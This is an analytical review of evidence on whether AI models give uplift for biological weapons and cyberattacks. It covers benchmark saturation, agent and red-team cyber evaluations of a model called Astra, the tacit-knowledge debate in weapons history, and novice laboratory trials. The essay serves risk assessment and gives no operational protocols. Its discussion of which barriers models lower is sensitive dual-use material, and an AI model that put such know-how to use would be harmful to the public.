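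Liu and colleagues also tried the task on a real robot, using OpenAI's older o4-mini-high. All three experiments produced DNA with the expected sequence. A human assistant told the model where each ingredient was, ran its programs and copied any error messages back to it. The model usually corrected an error on the first attempt. It succeeded more often than in the simulation, perhaps because the assistant kept running its programs until no errors remained, whereas in the simulation the model hadn't always checked them. So the model didn't need one part of the skill, noticing that something has gone wrong. The experiments also used a commercial kit with the manufacturer's test sample, which is probably an easy case.

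*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested whether agents can use specialised biological software. The researchers first gave seven models 32 questions about which program performs a given function and 29 about which program suits a given project. Six of the seven scored above 80% on the function questions when they could choose from a list of 53 programs. All seven did worse on the project questions, including the models that refused almost nothing. This looks like a gap between knowing a fact and applying it, but Lee and colleagues wrote the two groups of questions separately and warn that the project questions may simply be harder.

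They then asked agents to operate two of the programs. In one task, the agent received a scientific paper and its computer code, both without the tables of results, and had to calculate some of the missing numbers. Many of the models that attempted this succeeded in most of their runs, but few succeeded in all of them. Failures often came from a single mistake in calculation or data handling. Adding more biological information to the instructions didn't reliably help, so a lack of such information was probably not the main obstacle. The study compares the models with each other, not with specialists. It also provides little evidence of how well Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 can do this task, because refusals and safety filters blocked most of their attempts.

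Agent tests also measure the software that connects a model to its tools. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out how unfamiliar environments behave, rose from 63% to 99% with a different connecting program, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. But in Ríos-García and colleagues' study of scientific agents, the connecting software made almost no difference. An evaluator who has tried only one setup can't know whether the software affected the score.

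### Which questions still separate the models?

RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026) uses item response theory to study what existing biology benchmarks can still reveal about new models. It reports that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, though some difficult ones still distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that should, in theory, matter most for real risks.

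This counts against the idea that newer models only look better because they have perfected the easy questions. But it doesn't show whether they have become better at solving problems, because a difficult task may require only an obscure fact. The link to real risks is a theory that a benchmark alone can't confirm.

A test can stop being useful well before models reach 100%. OpenAI says TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it, although Astra got fewer than two-thirds of the marks even with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which uses the same format as its virology test, shows a similar pattern. In the Beam report, all 13 models whose weights anyone can download scored between 48% and 61%, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other. SecureBio measured 66% for Astra and 67% for its predecessor.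 The models may have reached the limit of what they can infer from a written description, or the answer key may be disputed or wrong for many of the questions they still miss, in which case a better model wouldn't score much higher. To find out, someone would have to review the questions that every strong model gets wrong.

### Epoch AI's critique

Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies' biology tests in June 2025 and concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Ho and Berg consider a low benchmark score reassuring but a high one ambiguous, because benchmarks leave out so much of real work.

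They also complained that the companies described most of their other tests too vaguely for anyone to judge them. In one of Anthropic's trials, for instance, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without a model. Those who had only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one of its warning levels at five times that, or 125%. Nobody could reach that level if the scale ended at 100%, but Anthropic hadn't said where the scale ended, even though publishing that detail would hardly have helped an attacker.

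Third, Ho and Berg say the tests barely covered two obstacles: manual skill that people acquire only by doing laboratory work, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. But they acknowledge that expert virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg therefore thought Anthropic had been largely right to add safeguards as a precaution, even though its tests hadn't shown that the danger was real.

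Some of this criticism is weaker now. In June 2025, the Virology Capabilities Test was the only one of the three most common public benchmarks that models hadn't saturated. In April 2026, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. OpenAI's report on Astra gives the number of experts who took each of its four tests, except the Gryphon set, and explains how OpenAI counted refusals. It also includes results from SecureBio, which partly addresses the concern that companies test their own products. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) also takes up the complaint about vague reports, comparing three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard called STREAM.

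The main objection still stands, because scores on three of OpenAI's four question sets are now above their warning levels and the company treats this only as a reason for precaution. OpenAI adds that laboratory studies may change its conclusion. Studies of people who use a model, such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), address part of what the question sets leave out.

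### Doing the work in computer security

In computer security, evaluators can check the work itself, because a program either breaks into the target or doesn't. WMDP also includes multiple-choice questions on computer security, but the six automated tests that OpenAI used for Astra in this field all set practical tasks with results that evaluators can check. In five of them, the model has to find or exploit flaws in software, and in the sixth it has to work out how programs function.

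Recall can still inflate the scores. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws that are already public, and Astra got full marks even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old flaws helped. In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another published one and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unreported flaws. Another test, SRE-Bench, contains 262 puzzles based on software that its makers wrote privately, so memory of the particular programs can't explain a model's score. A model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, and must meet six objectives to solve a puzzle. Astra solved 99% of the puzzles within four attempts, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6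 Sol.

The security company Irregular tested Astra at several levels of realism. Its results are in OpenAI's report and in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Kind of test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated challenges: solved at least once | 20 of 22 | not given |
| Long attack scenarios: solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Long attack scenarios: average success rate | 59% | 27% |
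| Real software and hardware: solved | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

An isolated challenge tests one skill, and the model can usually infer, if it isn't told, that there is something to find. Astra's success still varied by skill. It averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and on simulated network attacks, but 52% on avoiding detection. A long scenario also requires the model to put many steps in the right order and recover from mistakes. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but failed in about two of every five attempts. With real systems, nobody has planted a flaw or marked out a route. Most of the challenges that Irregular rated medium or hard remained unsolved, and neither model solved any of the seven in Irregular's top category.

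Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, meaning one with every available protection in place. Astra did better in tests by OpenAI's own specialists, who gave it web access, up to 64 assistant agents and many hours, but no ideas about where to look. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The results don't contradict each other because the targets differed, but Irregular's tests alone would have understated Astra's capability.

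Evaluators can see that a simulated attack succeeded without always knowing whether the model invented the method or remembered it. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra, for example, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from long simulated attacks, according to OpenAI. A remembered method that works does as much damage as an invented one, but it may not work on the next system, so the difference matters for predicting what happens there.

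## How much practical skill cannot be written down?

OpenAI's question writers could test only laboratory know-how that somebody had put into words. A language model can supply this kind of know-how, so a high score on a written test is a much stronger warning if it makes up most of what a novice lacks than if it makes up only a little. Specialists in biological weapons have argued for years about how much it covers, drawing on the history of weapons programmes and the concept of tacit knowledge, which began in an argument about who should run science.

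### The bicycle and the laser

In the years around the Second World War, some British scientists wanted the state to plan research. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, feared for the freedom of science. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the idea of tacit knowledge gave Polanyi an argument against planning. If a researcher's know-how is too personal for an official to possess, officials can't manage research well. Polanyi later summarized tacit knowledge by writing that "we can know more than we can tell."

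One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to tip to one side steers to that side, and the turn brings the bicycle upright. The turn that balances a lean of angle θ at speed v has a radius of

r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, that is about 29 metres. Hardly any cyclists know the formula, and learning it wouldn't help them, because they would fall off before they had finished the calculation. Someone can therefore write down the rule behind a skill without giving readers the skill.

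In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in physics. A Canadian laboratory had announced a new and fairly simple kind of laser, and British laboratories were trying to build their own. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported finding nobody who had built a working one from published articles alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from a go-between who had never built the laser wasn't enough, and some people failed even with a good contact.

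One thing the articles left out, Collins later wrote, was that a certain wire had to be short. Early builders had mounted some heavy parts in an awkward position that happened to keep it short, but they didn't mention this because they didn't know it mattered. A visitor who copied the arrangement got a working laser without knowing why. Someone who worked from the circuit diagram, which doesn't show wire lengths, could easily make the wire too long. Once physicists understood the reason, they could explain it in a sentence.

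So the laser study proves only that nobody had written down the builders' know-how yet, not that it couldn't be written down. Dennis gives a similar example from biology. When PCR, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

### Weak, somatic and communal knowledge

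In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge by why people don't state it. Relational knowledge is unstated because of how people deal with one another: they keep it secret, assume that everybody knows it or, as with the wire, don't realise that it matters. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, like knowing when drivers in a particular city will give way to a cyclist. Collins thought that only collective knowledge is hard to make explicit, even in principle. He thought somatic knowledge could be made explicit because engineers can build a machine that balances.

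Writers on biosecurity use a similar division. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an article from SecureBio, distinguish three kinds:

- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could put into words, or already have, but that often stays unstated or hard to find.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience.
- Communal tacit knowledge exists in the way people with different expertise work together.

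A garage has all three kinds of tacit knowledge. A mechanic who knows that one type of car won't start after heavy rain, but has never told anyone, has weak tacit knowledge. Being able to feel that a bolt is about to shear is somatic tacit knowledge. The third kind is shared across a group. If one mechanic understands gearboxes, another understands wiring, and each knows when to call the other over, they can do repairs together that neither could do alone.

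A language model could plausibly supply much of the weak kind, from an obscure document or by inference. It can describe a bodily skill, but the user still has to practise. Communal knowledge is harder to judge. A model trained on the work of many specialists may substitute for some absent colleagues, but it isn't present to observe what they would notice.

### Programmes that had the documents

The best-known argument that tacit knowledge limits weapons development comes from nuclear history. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the historical record and designers' recollections in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They found that physicists on the wartime American project had expected the design work to be easy. They recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory for that reason.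 Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff. They conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the craft.

Dennis adds that American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only 50 people at that level. A second American laboratory, which opened in 1952, had all the written knowledge of the first, yet its first two tests failed. A lack of tacit knowledge may explain the failures, but the new laboratory had also chosen unfamiliar designs and materials, so experienced designers might have failed too. Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but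 probably doesn't stop it.

For biological weapons, the main historian of the argument is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. Her *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) draws on the former American and Soviet programmes, among others, to argue that collecting the relevant information and expertise doesn't guarantee success. One of her cases resembles the laser study on a much larger scale. A Soviet institute developed a weapon and sent a distant factory extensive instructions and samples, but the factory needed five years to produce it. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* reports that the staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the instructions to the new site then took three more years of experiments.

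She objects to treating tacit knowledge as a set of tips that someone could write down. People may do something essential without being aware of it, teams know things that no member knows alone, and organisations have habits that help or hinder learning. When a team breaks up, its shared knowledge tends to disappear.

Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, agree that threat assessments often neglect tacit knowledge and that this distorts how people see the danger. But they argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded tacit knowledge. They wrote this years before chatbots, when the technology could only help people find and share what others had recorded.

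### Missing skill or bad organisation?

These programmes had many other problems, so their failures may be weak evidence about skill. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discussed this in a roundtable on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, which covers the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She attributes their results to three internal factors (work organisation, management style and social setting) and five external ones, such as foreign help, money and political support.

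That makes eight factors for five programmes. Even if each factor could only be favourable or unfavourable, they could combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways. One reviewer, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, asked for a table comparing the programmes factor by factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a table might oversimplify the complex ways the factors interact. She may be right, but then nobody can work out from these five cases how much missing skill contributed on its own.

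Another reviewer, Jacques Hymans, asked how the Soviet programme had achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as she claimed. He suggested that its size had protected scientists from political interference, whereas Iraqi scientists had no such protection. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that Soviet scientists had little freedom, and that some factory directors had found ways around the system. She pointed out that the South African programme had complete freedom, which its director used to enrich himself.

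Bad organisation and missing skill are hard to separate because the first causes the second. Iraq's government replaced experienced scientists with party loyalists, which left the programme without skilled people. Staff in the Soviet programme sometimes falsified results. People need honest feedback to develop skill, as Kahneman and Klein argued, and falsified results deny it to everyone who relies on them.

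Aum Shinrikyo's failure can be made to fit almost any explanation. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, notes that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors, engineers and microbiologists, and concludes that they lacked experience with the particular steps involved. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives more importance to secrecy and to a change of location that made the group lose some of its know-how. A commenter on Olvera's essay who had worked with DNA blamed freakish incompetence that might not happen again.

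The Soviet factory is better evidence because it allows a comparison within one organisation. The political system and the instructions stayed the same, but the gaps closed after experienced people visited. The visitors may also have brought extra labour and the authority to change things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their experience. But it suggests that personal know-how mattered even where the organisation was poor.

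It is less clear what this implies for a small group with an AI model. Such a group has no rival ministries or party officials to interfere, but it also has no experienced institute to ask for help. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a programme as successful only if it produced a weapon that could cause mass casualties, so a programme counted as a failure might still have been able to do serious harm.

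### Taking the barrier apart

In the RAND report *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) want evaluators to stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could put useful guidance about each one into words. By their definition, knowledge is no longer tacit once someone has expressed it in words.

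Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist with no real scientific training who taught himself from online sources to make an explosive. His notes show that he had to choose between alternatives and deal with repeated unexpected problems, so he was doing more than following instructions. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They also talked with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report that all three gave accurate guidance for a demanding virology task.

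The Norwegian's success disproves the claim that only trained people can manage such work. It doesn't show how often untrained people succeed, because we don't hear about those who tried and gave up. It also isn't evidence of uplift from AI, since he did the work before chatbots existed, but if the internet was enough for him, his case suggests that the barrier was lower than people thought. Complexity is also a poor measure of difficulty across fields. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination rarely matters in chemistry, whereas in biology a single stray bacterium can multiply and ruin a culture.

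The conversations show what the models could put into words but, as with the bicycle formula, not whether a reader could act on it. Brent and McKelvey make a strong case that models can help with unwritten know-how to some extent, but a weaker case for no longer treating it as a barrier at all.

Jia and colleagues instead estimate how long each skill takes to learn, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

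| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small amounts of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They argue that grouping all of these under one name makes the barrier look higher than it is. Basic laboratory skill is common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Olvera, by contrast, writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to measure liquids properly, though the reader who commented on her essay thought ordinary coordination was enough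 for most solutions. The two accounts may be compatible, since a person can make 50 attempts in a few days.

The ranking is more useful than treating practical skill as a single barrier, but it rests on scientists' judgement of their own craft, and nobody has measured the times. Most of the graduates also learned with teachers, working equipment and procedures that others had already tested, so their numbers are weak evidence of how fast someone learns alone.

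The larger disagreement is about which rows of the table matter. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices but hold that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that every form of tacit knowledge is necessary to repeat earlier work. The learning times can't settle this, because the answer depends on how often a procedure fails in a way its instructions don't cover. The Soviet factory had trained staff and full documents, yet it apparently ran into such problems for years.

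### Steady hands and strange failures

Learning a manual technique in a few days doesn't make someone good at diagnosing an unfamiliar failure. Similarly, following the instructions didn't prepare Hatano and Inagaki's greenhouse gardener for a broken heater.

But good technique does help with diagnosis, because it makes a failure more informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something is wrong with the materials for an experiment, in which case it always fails. Suppose also that a beginner's clumsiness ruins 30% of the experiments that would otherwise work, and an experienced person's only 2%. After one failure, the probability that the materials are at fault is

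- for the beginner, 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 27%
- for the experienced person, 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 85%.

The beginner should probably try again, while the experienced person should check the materials. If the beginner's slips are independent, the probability reaches 80% only after three failures in a row. When each attempt takes two weeks, the beginner works an extra month to reach a weaker conclusion, and still doesn't know what is wrong.

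A model could help here by suggesting causes and tests that the beginner wouldn't think of. Newer models do this well in writing, once somebody has described the failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that novices could use the advice, because they can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. That problem is serious if a wrong suggestion wastes weeks, but less so if the beginner can test each one in an hour. The model also can't consider what the beginner never noticed, such as a faint smell from a contaminated culture. Researchers have since put untrained people in laboratories to see how much of this matters in practice.

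### Rules that experts follow but don't state

Experts may be unable to explain what they do even when they are following a clear rule. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could find such rules by studying experts' behaviour. They used conversations in which a primary-school pupil made a mistake in mathematics, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. In earlier research, interviews with four expert tutors had produced a three-step guide: work out the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind that strategy.

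Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It wrote an eight-step guide. The researchers then recruited novices online, gave them one of several guides or none, and had them reply to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the experts' own guide the gap was 0.43, and with the model's guide it disappeared.

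Most of the gain was in tone, so this result doesn't prove that a model can say what experts can't. The model's guide clearly beat the experts' guide on caring, but the difference in usefulness could easily have been due to chance. One step in the model's guide was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies novices wrote with it opened with something like "Good try". That is good advice, but it isn't hard to put into words, and the experts' guide also mentioned encouragement, as one option among many.

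In a related test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. Its replies were about as good overall when it used general teaching tips from a college website as when it used the model's guide, though the model's guide did better on usefulness. When Cho and colleagues repeated the exercise with Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, its guides were worse than the experts' own. Experienced tutors who rated a sample of replies mostly agreed with GPT-4o's overall ranking, so the scores aren't arbitrary.

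The study shows that an expert's failure to state a rule is poor evidence that nobody can state it. An observer who compares many examples may find the rule, as someone eventually did with the short wire in the laser. In biosecurity terms, this was weak tacit knowledge, and models can apparently recover some of it even when nobody has written it down.

Tutoring by text is an easy case, though, because the transcript contains everything the expert did. A biologist's notes leave out how she held the instrument and what made her throw a sample away. To repeat the study in a laboratory, researchers would need detailed recordings of experts at work, including their failures. Olvera reports that pharmaceutical companies already run automated systems into which engineers have built some of this know-how, such as the right speeds and pauses for a particular task, but experts have to recalibrate the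 systems for each new task.

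## Can an untrained person do the work with an AI model's help?

In 2025 two groups of researchers gave novices much the same AI models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The models helped novices a great deal in one study, which had them answer biology questions at a computer, but much less, if at all, in the other, which had them work in a laboratory. Since the models were so similar, the difference must come from the tasks, the people or chance.

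### Biology on a screen

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from six written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, attempted longer computing tasks, usually one each. Everyone could search the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

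Zhang and colleagues write that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares odds, not percentages. Someone who is right 5% of the time has odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or being right about 18% of the time. The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is still a large effect but makes them roughly three and a half times as accurate.

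On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for virologists. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, compared with 31.0% for experts. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no models, so these results don't show that a novice with a model would beat an expert with one.

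On most of the tests, the best model scored higher alone than people using models did. On a test of molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%. Those novices could have roughly doubled their score by copying the model's answers. About 83% of the participants tried to check what the models told them. Checking is usually a good habit, but someone who can't judge an answer may well replace a right one with a wrong one. The participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

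In a written test, participants can hand in a model's text as their own answer. The study therefore measured mainly how much of a model's ability is retained when a novice relays its answers, and it adds little to what the models' own scores already showed about practical skill. The participants were also badly overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. Nearly 90% of those with models gave no sign that the models' safeguards had hindered them, though they may not have mentioned every difficulty.

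Two of the tests departed from this pattern. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. This is weak evidence, because a few participants had found questions from the exam posted in full online and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

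The other exception was a long virology task on which models gave no advantage (53.4% with them and 58.2% without). All the participants had been given the published paper behind the task, so they already had the main source a model might have helped them find. The result may also have been distorted because a required section was accidentally left out of the instructions and some models refused to help.

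### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory study by Active Site, a research nonprofit. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 156 hours in a laboratory between June and August 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using models, and then a statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off.

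The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Hong and colleagues call the second, third and fourth the core sequence, because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received a goal for each task, but no instructions or teaching. They had an equipped laboratory and a stock list that included things they didn't need. They could try as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged their samples didn't know who had used a model.

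This design tested much more than steady hands. A participant first had to find out what kind of procedure the goal called for, then choose materials, carry out the work and recognise when something had gone wrong. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded:

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
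| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

Five people completed the core sequence with only the internet (6.6%), and four completed it with models (5.2%).

The best evidence that models helped comes from the task of growing cells. If models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap in success rates this large in their favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider. In that group, 80% of those with models succeeded, against 62.5% of those without, a result chance would produce about 2.5% of the time. Hong and colleagues compared results on several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one such result could be luck. But the people with models also succeeded about six days sooner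 on average and needed fewer attempts.

Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without them on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would give, because anyone who finishes a task has also passed all its earlier steps, so a few capable people can raise a group's figures throughout. Some steps were also easy, such as starting a task or requesting materials. A separate analysis of how far each person got in each task avoids the problem of dependent steps. It estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

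### What the trial could have missed

The power of a trial is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had 90% power to detect a difference that large.

Far fewer people succeeded, which made a difference between the groups harder to detect. If models really double the odds of completing the sequence, raising the share who complete it from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models triple the odds, raising the share to about 17%, the chance was 73%. Two more successes among the people with models would have put their group ahead. The main result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned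 for, but weak evidence that models made no difference.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to learn more from the same data. The model allows for some people being better at laboratory work in general, and it assumes that AI help has a similar, though not identical, effect across tasks. The results for growing cells, where many people succeeded, can then help estimate the effect on tasks where few did.

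For a typical task of this kind, the combined estimate is that AI help multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices can do a task with only the internet, the best guess is that 14% could do it with a model, but anything from 7%, which would mean the model hinders them, to 26% is plausible. The estimate implies about a 14% probability that models don't help at all, and a fivefold or tenfold effect is very unlikely. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

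The trial may understate what a practised user could achieve. Its results come from the models of summer 2025 and from people who had just learned how to use them. Usage varied greatly, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, although one might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Yet those who used models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly better at growing cells. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), adds that others could take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

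Other features of the design made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. However, someone acting alone might have more time than the study's eight weeks. It isn't clear how these differences would affect uplift, since models might help a lot with planning and very little with setting up equipment.

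### Unskilled hands or wrong advice?

The trial's results, compared with the researchers' forecasts, suggest that a lack of manual skill was not the main reason so few people succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers expected from pilot tests that 53% of the internet group would succeed at growing cells, and 55% did. They expected 58.5% to succeed at assembling DNA, but only 18% did. They expected 42% to produce a virus, and 12% did, though people could try this only after succeeding with cells. Growing cells seems to depend heavily on careful handling and a trained eye, and biologists usually learn it from a mentor, so the group should have done badly at this task if manual skill had been the main obstacle.

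To assemble DNA, participants first had to choose the right combination of materials from a list and a method that would work with it, which they could do entirely at a computer. In the original count, 60 of the 77 people with AI models requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as if 44 people had known what to use but failed at the lab work.

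*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The researchers found that many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right, so they checked the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

| People with models who | Original count | Reanalysis |
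|---|---|---|
| requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| had the right combination | 56 | 33 |
| also used a workable method | not counted | 29 |
| completed the task | 12 | 12 |

Only 29 of the 56 people had any chance of success in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so success in the lab may have been about twice as common as it first seemed.

The change is even clearer among the 48 people who requested materials and failed. In the original count, four had the wrong materials and the other 44 (92%) failed at the bench. In the reanalysis, 31 had a combination or method that couldn't have worked, which leaves 17 (35%) who must have failed at the bench.

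The conversations suggest that many of the wrong choices came from the models' advice, which Rodriguez and colleagues found was often incorrect. Hong and colleagues had also noticed this. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the right ones at similar rates. A lack of tacit knowledge can't explain these mistakes, because everything needed to make the choice was available in writing. The models failed at written problem solving in the same year that o3 outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions.

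One reason may be that in the trial a novice, rather than an expert question writer, had to explain the problem to the model, perhaps without knowing that the full list of options mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2025 models handled poorly written requests much worse than 2026 models did.

The users' lack of knowledge also mattered, because a trained biologist would probably have noticed that a suggested combination couldn't work. Thirty-one people ended with an unworkable choice, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubt that novices can tell good suggestions from bad ones. This result doesn't support the stronger claim that only long practice in the lab would have helped them, because a correct answer might have been enough for some.

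Nobody can say how many more people would have completed the task if they had chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit on the success rate at the bench, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. If the other 31 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 13 more people would have completed the task, bringing the total to 25 of 77 (32%), compared with 18% of the internet group. If none of the 31 had the necessary manual skill, the result would have stayed at 16%.

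Counting only the last attempt may also exaggerate the role of bad choices. Someone who started with the right combination, spoiled it through clumsiness and then switched to a wrong one would count as having chosen wrongly. The 41% also doesn't measure uplift, because it describes only people who had models. The internet group completed this task about as often, so the wrong advice probably didn't leave novices much worse off. The models failed to help at a step where a correct answer could have made a large difference.

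Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in the trial. This fits the recent gains Ellison and colleagues found on difficult benchmark tasks. A repeat of the trial could therefore show more uplift. But a correct recommendation is only a written answer, and some people who received one would still fail at the lab work.

### The missing red button

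An earlier and much smaller trial shows in more detail how novices work with a model and laboratory equipment. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory, to carry out a three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model got through all three days, compared with one of those without it. Even if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four people with the model and three without it. Laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product for only three people with the model and two without it. One person in each group had therefore passed every daily check without making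 a detectable product, and a tester who relied on those checks would have counted both as successes.

An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial provides little evidence about how often novices succeed alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't think researchers should aim for statistical significance in trials like this. They recommend recording exactly where people go wrong and why.

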